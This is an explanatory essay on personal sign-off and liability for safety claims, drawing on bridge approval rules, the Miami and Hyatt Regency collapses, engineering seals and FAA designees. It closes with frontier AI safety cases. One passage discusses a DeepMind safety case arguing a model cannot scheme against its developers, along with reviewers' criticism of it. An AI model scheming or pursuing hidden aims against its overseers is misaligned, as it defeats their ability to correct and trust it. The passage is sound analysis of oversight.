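# Personal sign-off and professional liability for experts who endorse safety claims

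## What it means to sign for a safety claim

A personal sign-off is a named person's formal endorsement of a *safety claim*, which is a statement that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The next step may not go ahead without this sign-off. Engineers sign for bridges, independent assessors sign for changes to railways, and private specialists in the United States sign findings about aircraft on behalf of the aviation regulator. The signer may later have to explain the judgment, and in some industries may lose their licence, lose money or go to prison if it was wrong.

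### One footbridge, several signatures

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a busy dual carriageway. The safety claim is that the bridge will carry a dense crowd in winds up to a stated speed throughout its design life, as long as nobody drives a vehicle onto it. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure in National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a standard for British road bridges that a later version has since replaced.

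Before detailed calculations begin, the designer sets out the design's requirements in a document called the Approval in Principle, which covers the loads, methods of analysis, ground conditions and working life. The designer, an independent checker and the approving authority all sign it. It lapses after three years if construction has not begun, and any later deviation from it makes it invalid.

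The design team then does the analysis and draws the plans. Two people who know the calculation firsthand, the team leader and a principal of the firm, sign the team's certificate and give their names, positions and engineering qualifications. They certify that the team used "reasonable professional skill and care", aiming to ensure that the design follows the agreed criteria and that the drawings match the design. They do not certify that the bridge will stand up, though a member of the public might expect them to.

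More demanding structures require more independent checkers. For the simplest structures, a second engineer from the design team is enough. For the most demanding class, which includes this footbridge, the checkers must come from a separate organisation, and the authority must agree that they have the experience and competence. They build their own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designers, though the two teams may talk to make sure their results are comparable. If the teams cannot resolve a disagreement, they must tell the authority at once. The checker's signature therefore adds the conclusion of a second, independent analysis.

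Next, an engineer with delegated power signs for the authority, and only then may construction start. This engineer does not redo the calculations, and National Highways warns designers that the authority will not review any they send in with the Approval in Principle. The designer and the checker keep all of their own responsibilities after the authority signs.

Once the bridge is built, the contractor and a works examiner certify that the builders followed the drawings and the specification. They may list specific exceptions but may not add general caveats or disclaimers. The public may not use the bridge until the authority has accepted this certificate, although the authority can agree to an interim one while the final paperwork is being completed.

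### Four things a signature can assert

These signatures assert quite different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| What the signer asserts | On the footbridge | How it could turn out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The contractor ran the load test." | The test records show that nobody ran it. |
| A procedure | "The design follows the agreed standard." | A comparison with the standard turns up a departure. |
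| An opinion | "In my judgment the remaining risk is acceptable." | Other experts testify that no competent engineer would have thought so. |
| A decision | "I authorise the public to use the bridge." | It cannot be false, only unwise or beyond the signer's powers. |

All four appear in the model certificates that National Highways supplies. The contractor certifies as fact that the workforce built, commissioned and tested the structure. An examiner may only audit whether people followed the quality-control procedures, without vouching for the concrete itself. The checker of certain temporary works, such as the props that hold a span during construction, certifies that "in our opinion" the proposals are satisfactory for safety, and accepts responsibility only towards the organisation that ordered the works. The authority records a decision with the word "agreed".

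The word "certify" can introduce any of the first three. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5*, an engineer who certifies something expresses a professional opinion about the facts or findings and gives no warranty or guarantee. A certification that reads like a statement of fact may therefore be an opinion in law.

The collapse of a real footbridge shows how much a certificate can leave out. On 15 March 2018, the 174-foot main span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road that was partly open to traffic, killing six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), recounts that the design firm, FIGG, had hired another firm, Louis Berger, to do an independent peer review for $61,000. Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed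 letters (the seal is a licensed engineer's personal stamp) certifying that independent review had verified the plans, that all review comments "have been adequately resolved", and that the plans complied with state and federal requirements.

Those requirements called for the reviewer to examine the structure at each phase of construction. The engineer had modelled only the finished bridge, as a single structure, and had not analysed the joints where its members met. The engineer told investigators that the original suggestion had included that analysis, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and budget for it. The span failed at one of those joints during construction. The NTSB identified FIGG's load and capacity calculations for that joint and its connection to the deck as the probable cause, and the inadequate review as a contributing cause. ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction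 Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* quotes the vice chairman as saying that the reviewer cut its bid by 43 percent to get the business and also reduced the scope of the review.

The letters asserted a fact (a review took place), a procedure (the plans comply) and, in the word "adequately", a little opinion. A reader could not tell from them that the review had skipped the joints and the construction stages.

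### Why ask for a person's name

Firms often certify bridges in their own names. Regulators who also want an individual's name usually have three aims.

Personal sign-off is meant to make the signer more careful. Someone who expects to answer for a judgment has a reason to check it again, or to ask for analysis that the budget didn't cover, though people may not actually behave this way.

They also want to give the signer the power to refuse. If the work cannot proceed without a signature, an engineer under pressure can withhold it, and a manager in a hurry has to deal with the objection. The signer has this power only if the work really does stop. In Miami, the state's rules called for a certification letter from the reviewer when the plans were 90 percent complete. Louis Berger, the reviewer, never provided one, and the state transportation department had agreed to accept the 90 percent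 plans for the superstructure without the review documents. After the collapse, the department said the final letters had met the intent of the missing ones.

They also want outsiders to know whom to ask. When cracks appear, an inspector or an injured person's lawyer needs to find somebody who can explain why the experts thought the structure was sound. The Miami investigators learned what the review had covered by interviewing the engineer who did it. A name is useful for this even if the signer had no real power to refuse, but in that case the arrangement mostly gives people somebody to blame.

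### What the signer answers for, and who pays

*Accountability* means having to explain and answer for a judgment, whether or not the law attaches a penalty. A checker who has to defend a disputed wind load to the approving authority is accountable for it. *Liability* is legal exposure to damages, fines, loss of a licence or prosecution. The checker is also liable if a court can order her to compensate an injured pedestrian.

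Most liability for professional work depends on the *standard of care*, the level of skill and diligence that a court or licensing board expects of a competent member of the profession, which is well short of perfection. *Do You Know the Standard of Care?* (Dal Pino, 2014), a white paper for American structural engineers, quotes a California court on people who hire experts: "They purchase service, not insurance." Courts mostly find the standard by looking at custom, relying on expert witnesses who testify to what other engineers do. But following custom is not always enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the defence argued that carrying a radio to check for bad weather was not yet customary in the trade, and the court held that the custom itself was inadequate. The case fits better as one of negligence, in which the court would not let an industry set its own standard, though Dal Pino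 treats it as close to strict liability.

*Negligence* is falling below the standard of care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a model jury instruction, defines it as failing to use reasonable care to prevent harm, either by acting or by failing to act. An injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. A bridge designer who leaves out the wind load, when any competent designer would have included it, has breached the duty. If a lorry then hits a pier and brings the bridge down, the claim against the designer fails because the omission did not cause the collapse.

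*Gross negligence* is a much more serious failure. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) describes it as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would do. Signing the check certificate without opening the calculations is a plausible example. The Massachusetts court instruction *Gross Negligence* treats it as differing from ordinary negligence in degree, and does not require proof that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. Other legal systems require conscious indifference to the danger, which is harder to prove.

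*Strict liability* does not depend on fault. A contractor who demolishes the old bridge with explosives may owe damages if a fragment hits a passer-by, however careful the crew was. According to Dal Pino, strict liability rarely applies to engineering services unless the engineer took part in such an unusually dangerous activity or in creating a product.

Someone other than the person at fault often pays. Under *employer's liability for staff* (lawyers call it vicarious liability), a firm is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so a pedestrian hurt by a designer's mistake would normally sue the design firm. An *indemnity* is a promise to pay the signer's legal costs and damages. The town might give one to an outside checker who would otherwise turn the job down. *Professional indemnity insurance*, which Americans usually call professional liability insurance,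 pays claims over a professional's mistakes, up to a limit and with exclusions.

One of those exclusions surprises people because clients sometimes write into a contract that the engineer will work to the "highest" or "best" standard. Dal Pino warns that policies typically cover only the ordinary standard of care, so the insurer may refuse to pay if the engineer meets that standard but not the higher one. The client may then have only the engineer's own assets to claim against, and neither an insurer nor an employer can restore a lost licence.

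### Safety cases, and judgment where the evidence runs out

Engineers design an ordinary footbridge using settled knowledge, much of it written into standards. For systems where following a standard is not enough, many industries use a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. For the footbridge, the objective might be a yearly chance of collapse below a stated figure. The scope would be pedestrians only, in winds up to a stated speed. The evidence would be calculations and test results, and the argument would explain why they are enough to show that the bridge meets the objective. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. As with the footbridge, one party produces the case, another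 reviews it, and a third (sometimes the reviewer again) decides.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan stress that a proper case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. Done badly, it becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that justifies a conclusion already reached. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

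Now suppose the footbridge is the first one made from a new composite. The laboratory has tested samples for eighteen months, but the bridge has to last for decades. Somebody has to judge whether the test results will hold for that long, and no standard can replace that judgment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats structured expert judgment as its own category of evidence, for use where empirical evidence is incomplete. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which concerns AI companies' policies for managing risk, ranks expert opinion below empirical evidence, partly because the experts may be biased. The newer a system is, the more its safety case relies on such judgment, and the more the person signing it is giving an opinion.

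The question of personal sign-off is now open for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, have included safety cases in their safety policies, and an Illinois law of July 2026 requires the lead auditor of a large developer to sign for the audit's results. Nobody has settled what such a signer can honestly assert or what the signer should stand to lose.

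In an illustrative safety case for a frontier system, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that the system have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Judgment has to fill large gaps here, because no test programme could directly measure a probability that small. The evidence they list includes a consultation with named experts to decide which capabilities should count as red lines, so expert opinion also influences what the tests look for.

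Google DeepMind has written a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by the case's outside reviewers, recommends that any doubts remaining about a safety-critical system be ones whose risk someone has assessed, communicated and accepted. DeepMind had listed objections that could defeat its argument but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of how large those risks were and no explanation of why anyone should accept them.

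## The professional engineer's seal

Licensed engineers in the United States sign off a design with a personal seal, like the one on the Miami reviewer's letters. The seal bears the engineer's name and licence number and goes on the drawings beside a signature and a date. In each state, a board made up mostly of members of the professions it regulates issues licences and can suspend or revoke them. The rules vary by state, and Missouri's deserve the closest look because two court cases there tested how much responsibility an engineer takes on by sealing a drawing.

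### From licence to stamp

A licence does not entitle an engineer to seal whatever arrives on the desk. The engineer must also have been in *responsible charge* of the work, which means having direct control of it and personally supervising it. The American Bar Association's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018) reproduces Alabama's rules, which break this down into four conditions. An engineer was in responsible charge of a document only if:

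- the client asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work directly;
- the engineer supervised its preparation and contributed to it before it was finished;
- the engineer reviewed the final version;
- the engineer had the authority to change it, and made whatever changes it needed.

In the hypothetical footbridge project, the leader of the design team would meet all four conditions. The independent checker would not meet the last one, because she can object to the drawings but cannot change them. She could still seal her own report.

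Missouri engineers must seal all their final drawings, specifications, reports and certifications of construction. The Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors, and Professional Landscape Architects' *Seals*, a set of rules last amended in 2018, requires them to sign, seal and date every sheet of a set of drawings. Anyone who later revises a sheet must seal and explain the revision. Preliminary drawings need no seal but must carry a conspicuous notice that nobody should build from them. If an engineer sends out a file that the recipient can edit, the digital signature must become invalid as soon as anyone changes the data, so the sign-off covers only the exact version the engineer sealed.

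Under Missouri's statute (January 2025 text, published by FindLaw), the seal is "the legal equivalent of the licensee's signature", and an engineer who seals documents is "personally responsible for the contents of all such documents". The engineer may attach a statement specifying which documents, or parts of documents, the seal covers and disclaiming responsibility for the rest. In Alabama, an engineer who signs beside a seal also certifies that they are competent in the subject.

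Alabama also has a rule for certifications that someone else drafts for an engineer to sign. The engineer must check whether the wording goes beyond her competence, the services she provided or the work she controlled. If it does, she must narrow it or decline to sign, and the board can discipline her if she signs anyway. An engineer can cite this duty when a client pressures her to sign.

### Sealing another person's work

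Both states forbid engineers from sealing work that they neither prepared nor controlled. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), wrote in 2015 that misuse of the seal is among the most common matters that state boards decide.

Hoke describes a case in which a design firm abandoned a half-built church with a geodesic dome after a dispute over fees, and the county revoked the building permit. The client found a civil engineer to take over the project. He replaced the first firm's seal and title block on the plans with his own and attached a note saying that he took no responsibility for the design and was signing only to affirm that he would oversee construction. The state board fined him $1,500, and ASCE's conduct committee recommended a formal letter of admonition. Hoke explains that by sealing the plans he accepted responsibility for the design, so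 he first had to check that it was safe, even though he had openly disclaimed that responsibility in his note.

Bruce Bird did nearly the opposite, and his board punished him much more severely. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008) describes how a builder, Landmark, hired the architect Allen McInnis to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city wanted changes. McInnis made them, billed Landmark an extra $17,000 and refused to sign or seal the plans until it paid. Landmark went to Bird instead. He did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. McInnis complained to the board and told the police that his drawings had been stolen.

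The board alleged that Bird had sealed drawings that were largely McInnis's work without having supervised McInnis. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard. The board suspended Bird's licence for three years, followed by a year of probation, but a lower court put the penalty on hold while the case went through the courts.

The Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed the decision. It reasoned that the supervision requirement is meant to make engineers oversee unlicensed staff, such as drafters, and that it made no sense to require Bird to supervise another licensed professional with whom he had no connection. The court also found that the board had misread the word "prepared". An engineer can prepare a document without drafting it from scratch; otherwise nobody could reuse a standard detail from a textbook. Bird had reviewed the whole set thoroughly, and nothing in the record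 suggested that he had skipped any necessary recalculation. Because he had not marked McInnis's share as excluded, he had taken responsibility for the whole set, which he accepted. The judges also observed that the complaint looked like part of a fee dispute, and that licensing exists to protect the public, not licensees' income.

Two years later the legislature amended the statute. The act, published by the Missouri House of Representatives, added that engineers "shall either prepare or personally supervise the preparation of all documents sealed". Bird would probably still have a good defence, even though the amendment seems to give the board what it wanted. The new sentence keeps the word "prepare", which the court had interpreted to include a thorough review of somebody else's drawings, and it makes engineers responsible for sealed documents "whether prepared or drafted by another licensee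 or not". His defence would be weaker in Florida, where, according to Hoke, a successor engineer must be able to produce evidence of having re-created all the original engineer's work, though the plans need not be redrawn. The states agree that signers must know the work at first hand, but differ on how much of it a successor must repeat.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The judges in Bird's case relied on an earlier case about engineers who had sealed and approved drawings without checking them. That case followed a collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two walkways hanging across its atrium fell into a lobby where 1,500 to 2,000 people had gathered, killing 114 and injuring at least 186.

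*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, describes the roles of the engineers and the steel fabricator. G.C.E. International provided the structural engineering for a total fee of $247,500. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the structural design, and his seal was on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer on his staff, ran the project day to day. Havens Steel Company fabricated the steel.

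The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods, three on each side, ran from the atrium roof down through both walkways, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. Havens had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods instead. The first set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the second would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

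The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or about 71,000 each. Leave out the people standing on them, and suppose that the six rods shared the weight equally:

| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load on each rod at the roof | 142,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,700 lb | 142,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,700 lb |
| Load on each fourth-floor connection | 71,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 11,800 lb | 142,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,700 lb |

The new arrangement may have looked harmless because the load on the roof stayed the same. The change is like one involving two people hanging from a rope. While both grip the rope, each person's hands hold up one body. If the lower person lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the load on the rope is the same, but the upper person's hands now hold up two bodies.

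The connections were too weak even before the change of rods. Federal investigators found that the original version had 60 percent of the capacity that the city's building code required. The change doubled the load on the connections, and the investigators put the capacity of those actually built at 31 percent of the requirement. NIST (2011), the federal standards agency whose predecessor ran the investigation, gives insufficient capacity in these connections as the most probable cause of the collapse. The design had no redundancy, so once one connection on a walkway failed, the others would fail too. A third walkway hung separately and stayed up, but it also had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building.

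### Four missed chances

The first came with the structural drawings. Duncan testified that he meant Havens to design the connections, as fabricators often did. But his drawings left out the loads Havens would have needed, and they showed connections that looked finished, so Havens assumed Duncan had designed them. Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either party could have designed the connections, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

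Havens then asked for the second set of rods. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a case study on engineering.com, dates the change to January and February 1979 and notes that the parties later disagreed about what they had communicated. By Gillum's account, summarised in a 2007 column by Hoke, the engineers approved the change by telephone on the understanding that a written request would follow, but it never came. When one of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, he said it was, without having done the calculations.

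The third chance was the review of the shop drawings, the detailed plans from which a fabricator cuts steel. Havens had become too busy to draw them and passed the job to an outside detailer, who also assumed the connections had already been designed. When the drawings reached G.C.E., a technician questioned the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two. Duncan replied that the two-rod arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but nobody did one, and Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings.

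The last missed chance is the hardest to excuse. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to inspect all the hotel's connections himself. G.C.E. then reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and "found them to be satisfactory", although it had checked only the roof steel.

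### A duty that engineers cannot delegate

In his defense, Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. He also testified that Havens's staff did not work under his direction, and that he could not accept responsibility for people he had no authority over.

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected both arguments. Engineers could delegate the work but not the responsibility for it. Under the statute then in force, an engineer who sealed any plan was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed parts of it in writing, and Gillum had disclaimed nothing. Custom was irrelevant where the statute was this plain. This ruling went further than *T.J. Hooper*, in which the court considered the custom and found it inadequate.

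Gillum's own firm had to approve the shop drawings before anyone could build from them, and he could have refused. This weakens his point about authority. The point is still a serious one, since he did not control how Havens's people worked and it seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot control.

Missouri's licensing tribunal used the more demanding definition of gross negligence, "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Duncan met that definition through his conduct throughout the project, from the first drawings to the recheck that was never done. Gillum met it by sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure anybody else had. The judges added that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm a design could do, so a lapse that would be mere inattention on a harmless job can amount to indifference when lives depend on the design.

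Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, points out that the firm had presumably adopted its checking policy to reduce its risk, but the policy became evidence against the firm once it failed to follow it. He also finds it hard to believe that the number of deaths had no influence on the outcome, though it should have had no bearing on whether the engineers had been grossly negligent.

Missouri has since narrowed the statute. The version in Justia's *2005 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2005) no longer mentions the whole engineering project and makes engineers responsible for the documents they seal. In Bird's case, though, the judges still reasoned that an engineer who fails to identify a colleague's share of the work takes responsibility for the entire project.

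### What the engineers lost

The state's Administrative Hearing Commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision. In January 1986 the board revoked Duncan's and Gillum's licences and the firm's certificate to practise. An appeal failed two years later, although the judges struck out one finding against Gillum about the false assurances over the atrium recheck because the board had never formally charged him with it.

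Gillum also lost his licences in other states, according to a 1988 order of the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing. Alabama revoked his licence within five months, relying on Missouri's documents. Colorado, which had licensed him in 1955, suspended him in November 1986 and accepted the surrender of his licence the next year. Wisconsin accepted a surrender in 1988. None of these boards retried the engineering questions, so one adverse finding ended his right to practise in four states.

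Gillum's professional society, ASCE, was divided over how guilty he was. (Duncan was not a member.) Gillum told ASCE that he had about ten associate engineers under him, each supervising six or seven projects, so he answered for some 60 or 70 projects at a time and had to trust the person in charge of each. According to Hoke, ASCE's conduct committee still found that the seal made him responsible for every element of the structural design, and it recommended expelling him. The board of direction instead suspended his membership for three years. It called him "vicariously responsible" for the disaster, meaning responsible for the failures of others, "but not guilty of gross negligence nor of unprofessional conduct".

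The disagreement was also about what a seal means. The committee treated sealing a drawing as a personal statement about its contents, which was false if the engineer had not looked at them. ASCE's board treated Gillum more like the head of an organisation who takes the blame for a subordinate. The state tribunal had held him responsible in both ways. On the evidence, the committee had the better case, because Gillum had also failed to do things that were his own job. But 60 or 70 projects are too many for one person to know at first hand, and a licensing system that lets an engineer seal drawings for that many encourages engineers to accept responsibility for work they have not checked.

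A guest suing for negligence would have to prove that the engineers' failure caused the injury, but discipline requires no such proof. The tribunal had found that the engineers' drawings wrongly called for ordinary steel in the rods instead of high-strength steel. On appeal, the engineers argued that this mistake had caused nothing because the rods had not broken. The Missouri Court of Appeals answered that causation and injury play no part in discipline. The breach of duty had occurred at the latest when the builders put the design into the hotel with the engineers' approval, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen.

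The contrast with criminal law is less sharp. The judges saw no substantial difference between the tribunal's definition of gross negligence and Missouri's definition of criminal recklessness, but discipline was meant to protect the public, not to punish. That is partly why the board could discipline Gillum for Duncan's failures as well as his own, and why its charges could be less specific than an indictment. Missouri did, however, make it a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans they had neither prepared nor personally supervised.

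### Engineers who never seal anything

Most engineers who work for manufacturers never seal a drawing, because licensing laws commonly exempt them under what lawyers call the *industrial exemption*. The Missouri version that applied to the Hyatt covered a manufacturer's full-time employees if their engineering related to "the manufacture, sale or installation of the products" of their employer. It probably covered Havens's own engineers. The judges thought it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to let licensed engineers escape responsibility by relying on people it had excused from licensing.

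The current wording, which Counsel Stack publishes, adds the condition that the work "does not affect the health, safety, and welfare of the public". Taken literally, this would deny the exemption to anyone who designs a product that could hurt someone, including most things with an engine, a battery or a blade. A board that enforced it literally would have to license much of the engineering staff of any car or appliance maker in the state.

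The exemption has a reasonable rationale. A building is usually one of a kind, so nobody can test it to destruction before people move in, and the firm that designed it may be gone by the time it cracks. A manufacturer can break prototypes, fix the design between batches and recall what it has sold, and it remains liable for defects. But under the exemption, no individual risks losing a licence if the product is unsafe. A manager can ship a product over an engineer's safety objection, because these laws don't require the engineer's signature. Unless another law applies, as it does for aircraft, the company alone is responsible for the safety claim. A frontier AI model is also a company-built product, and ordinary licensing law gives no obvious reason for anyone to seal one.

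### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed the idea soon afterwards. Its council thought that a system designed around civil engineers did not suit the way software companies work, and that many of the best developers would be unable to qualify. It also argued that the field knew too little about how to build reliable software for a licence to guarantee anyone's competence, so licensing would give the public false assurance. The same objection could be made to licensing in frontier AI, which also has no agreed safety standard.

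The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed a national licensing exam for software engineers with two electrical and computer engineering organizations and the Texas licensing board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten licensing boards wrote letters in support. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs such exams, first offered it in 2013.

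Only 81 candidates took the exam over its first five annual sittings, about 16 a year, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES policy calls for a review whenever an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The reviewing committee considered the low numbers and the prospects of raising them, then recommended ending the exam. NCEES withdrew it after the April 2019 sitting.

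The official reason was therefore a lack of candidates, and NCEES took no position on whether the ACM had been right. Candidates were most likely scarce because almost no software work required a licence. A structural engineer needs one because a city will not issue a building permit without sealed plans, but software companies could release their products without anybody's seal.

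## Private experts who sign for the aviation regulator

An American aircraft maker, like any other manufacturer, can employ unlicensed engineers. But it cannot sell a new type of airliner until someone acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has found that the design meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA has too few staff to make all these findings itself, so it authorises private experts to make many of them. Some of these experts work for the company whose aircraft they are judging.

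### Designees and unit members

A federal statute, 49 USC 44702(d), lets the head of the FAA authorize a "qualified private person" to do the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and to issue the certificate. Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the kinds of *designee*, the private people given this authority. The FAA's *Designee & Delegation Types* lists engineers, doctors who examine pilots, examiners who give flying tests and several other specialists.

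Private engineers who sign on behalf of the FAA are called Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs). According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), an FAA office appoints each one by name in a technical field such as structures, engines or flight testing. A company DER may approve data only for their employer, while a consultant DER may work for any client. The same person can hold both appointments.

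Large manufacturers mostly use an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) instead. The FAA gives its authority to the company, which sets up an internal unit to exercise it. The employees who make the findings are called *ODA unit members*.

| | DER | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the FAA's authority | The individual | The company |
| Who selects the person | The FAA | The company, subject since 2022 to the FAA's approval |
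| Can the authority extend to issuing a design certificate? | Never | Yes, at some organisations |

### One approval on Form 8110-3

DERs record their approvals on Form 8110-3. *Documenting Compliance Findings*, an FAA guide to the form, uses the example of installing a cabinet in a Bell 222 helicopter. The applicant gives a structural DER a three-page package of sketches and a stress report. The sketches are *descriptive data*, which define what the installer will build. The stress report is *substantiating data*, the evidence that the design meets the rules.

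The DER checks whether the report shows that the design complies with each applicable structural rule. Other engineers may help, and the DER may name them on the form, but only the DER signs and takes responsibility. The FAA forbids DERs to sign until all the evidence is available and they understand it.

The DER then fills in the form, identifying the helicopter, the applicant, each document with its date and revision, and the paragraphs of the regulations that the data satisfy. On an older edition of the form, the FAA's *Statement of Compliance With The Federal Aviation Regulations*, the DER certifies above the signature that the data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply". The DER ticks a box to approve the data or, if their authority is limited, to recommend approval. By signing, the DER therefore asserts that a procedure was followed and that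 the design meets a standard. This also involves opinion wherever the rules require engineering judgment.

In one version of the example, the DER approves only the structural aspects of the cabinet. Notes on the form exclude the fire rules for cabin interiors and the inspection of the finished interior from the approval. In another version, the DER approves all the engineering aspects and must add that the form "constitutes FAA approval of all the engineering data" needed for the alteration. The documents are the same in both versions, but the DER is responsible for much more in the second. A DER's signature covers only what the form lists, unlike Gillum's seal on the Hyatt drawings, which covered everything he had not disclaimed.

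The FAA keeps several decisions for itself. It decides which rules apply to a new design, grants exemptions, and sets special conditions where the ordinary rules don't fit. Only the FAA may interpret an unclear regulation or determine that an aircraft in service is unsafe. An applicant who wants to use an unproven technology must ask the FAA whether a designee should make the finding, and the FAA usually approves the test plans for novel materials and techniques itself. Delegation is therefore meant for questions with established answers, and the FAA decides those where a signer would have to rely on judgment alone.

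DERs must examine their part of the work more thoroughly than the FAA has to. A draft revision of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* explains that the agency's own engineers may give data only a cursory review if they trust the applicant or the designee, but DERs must review all the pertinent data.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. No official procedure exists for withdrawing a submitted Form 8110-3. A DER who discovers an error in data for a repair must alert the applicant and the FAA. Once a mechanic has carried out the repair, the only formal way to correct it is an airworthiness directive, a binding order that the FAA may issue only if the legal conditions are met.

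### The regulator's work without the regulator's protection

If a DER and an FAA engineer each miss the same error in a stress report and somebody dies, the FAA's *Employee Indemnification Policy and Procedures* (Order 2300.2A) allows the agency to pay a judgment against its engineer for work within the scope of the job. Payment is discretionary and depends on available funds. The engineer will generally also get a government lawyer, and in an ordinary negligence suit the United States may replace the engineer as defendant.

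DERs do not have these protections. The FAA's *Order 8000.95D*, its current policy on individual designees, states that a designee is not a government employee and "is not federally protected for the work performed or the decisions made". The 2017 handbook adds that DERs are subject to general tort law, under which injured people sue for negligence, and that the FAA "cannot shelter or protect DERs from the consequences of their findings". It advises company DERs to ask whether their employer will indemnify them.

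An injured person might prefer to sue the government, which can always pay. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, but one obstacle is the designee's status. In *Leone v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the doctors who examine pilots for the FAA were not government employees under the Act, because the agency did not control how they worked in detail. The reasoning probably extends to consultant DERs. A claimant could still argue that the FAA has more control over DERs, because they must follow the same procedures as FAA engineers when they make findings.

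The claimant might instead blame the FAA for supervising the designee badly. The second obstacle, an exception for discretionary government decisions, then applies. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court heard claims over a fire aboard a Boeing 707 that had killed more than 120 people near Paris. The claimants argued that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified the aircraft with a lavatory waste bin that did not meet the fire rules. The court held that the exception barred the claims because whether to spot-check manufacturers' work, and how closely, was a policy decision.

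Neither case directly concerned a negligent DER, but together they make a claimant unlikely to recover damages from the government. The likely defendants are the DER and, for a company DER, the employer. Consultant DERs are the most exposed to liability because they exercise public authority without the backing of a large employer or the government.

### Losing a designation

The FAA can take away a designation far more easily than Missouri could revoke the Hyatt engineers' licences. The statute lets it rescind a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate, and the FAA describes designation in its policy as "a privilege, not a right". Appointments expire after a year unless the designee gets an extension. The FAA will not reappoint anyone whose designation it has ended "for cause", which includes poor performance and misconduct. A company DER's authority ends automatically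 when they leave the company, so an employer can remove a troublesome signer by dismissing them.

*Wright-Smith v. FAA*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 2024, shows that a terminated designee has little recourse in court. Elizabeth Wright-Smith had examined balloon pilots in New Mexico for ten years, and the record contained no negative evaluations. In July 2023 an anonymous complainant told an FAA hotline that she had threatened a repair station to stop it from servicing a competitor's balloons. She denied it. The station's two owners gave investigators one account in person and later contradicted it in writing. The investigators relied on the in-person account, discounted the written statements and concluded that the allegation was true. The FAA ended her designation that September, citing lack of integrity, misconduct and an inability to work constructively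 with others.

Because the statute allows termination for any reason, the judges could ask only whether the FAA had followed its own procedures. They found that it had not, because its policy at the time gave designees an appeal, which was meaningless unless they knew the reasons for their termination, and the FAA had "provided conclusions, not reasons". Wright-Smith still lost because the judges decided that the vague notice had not harmed her case. An investigator had read the complaint to her, and her appeal had answered it in detail.

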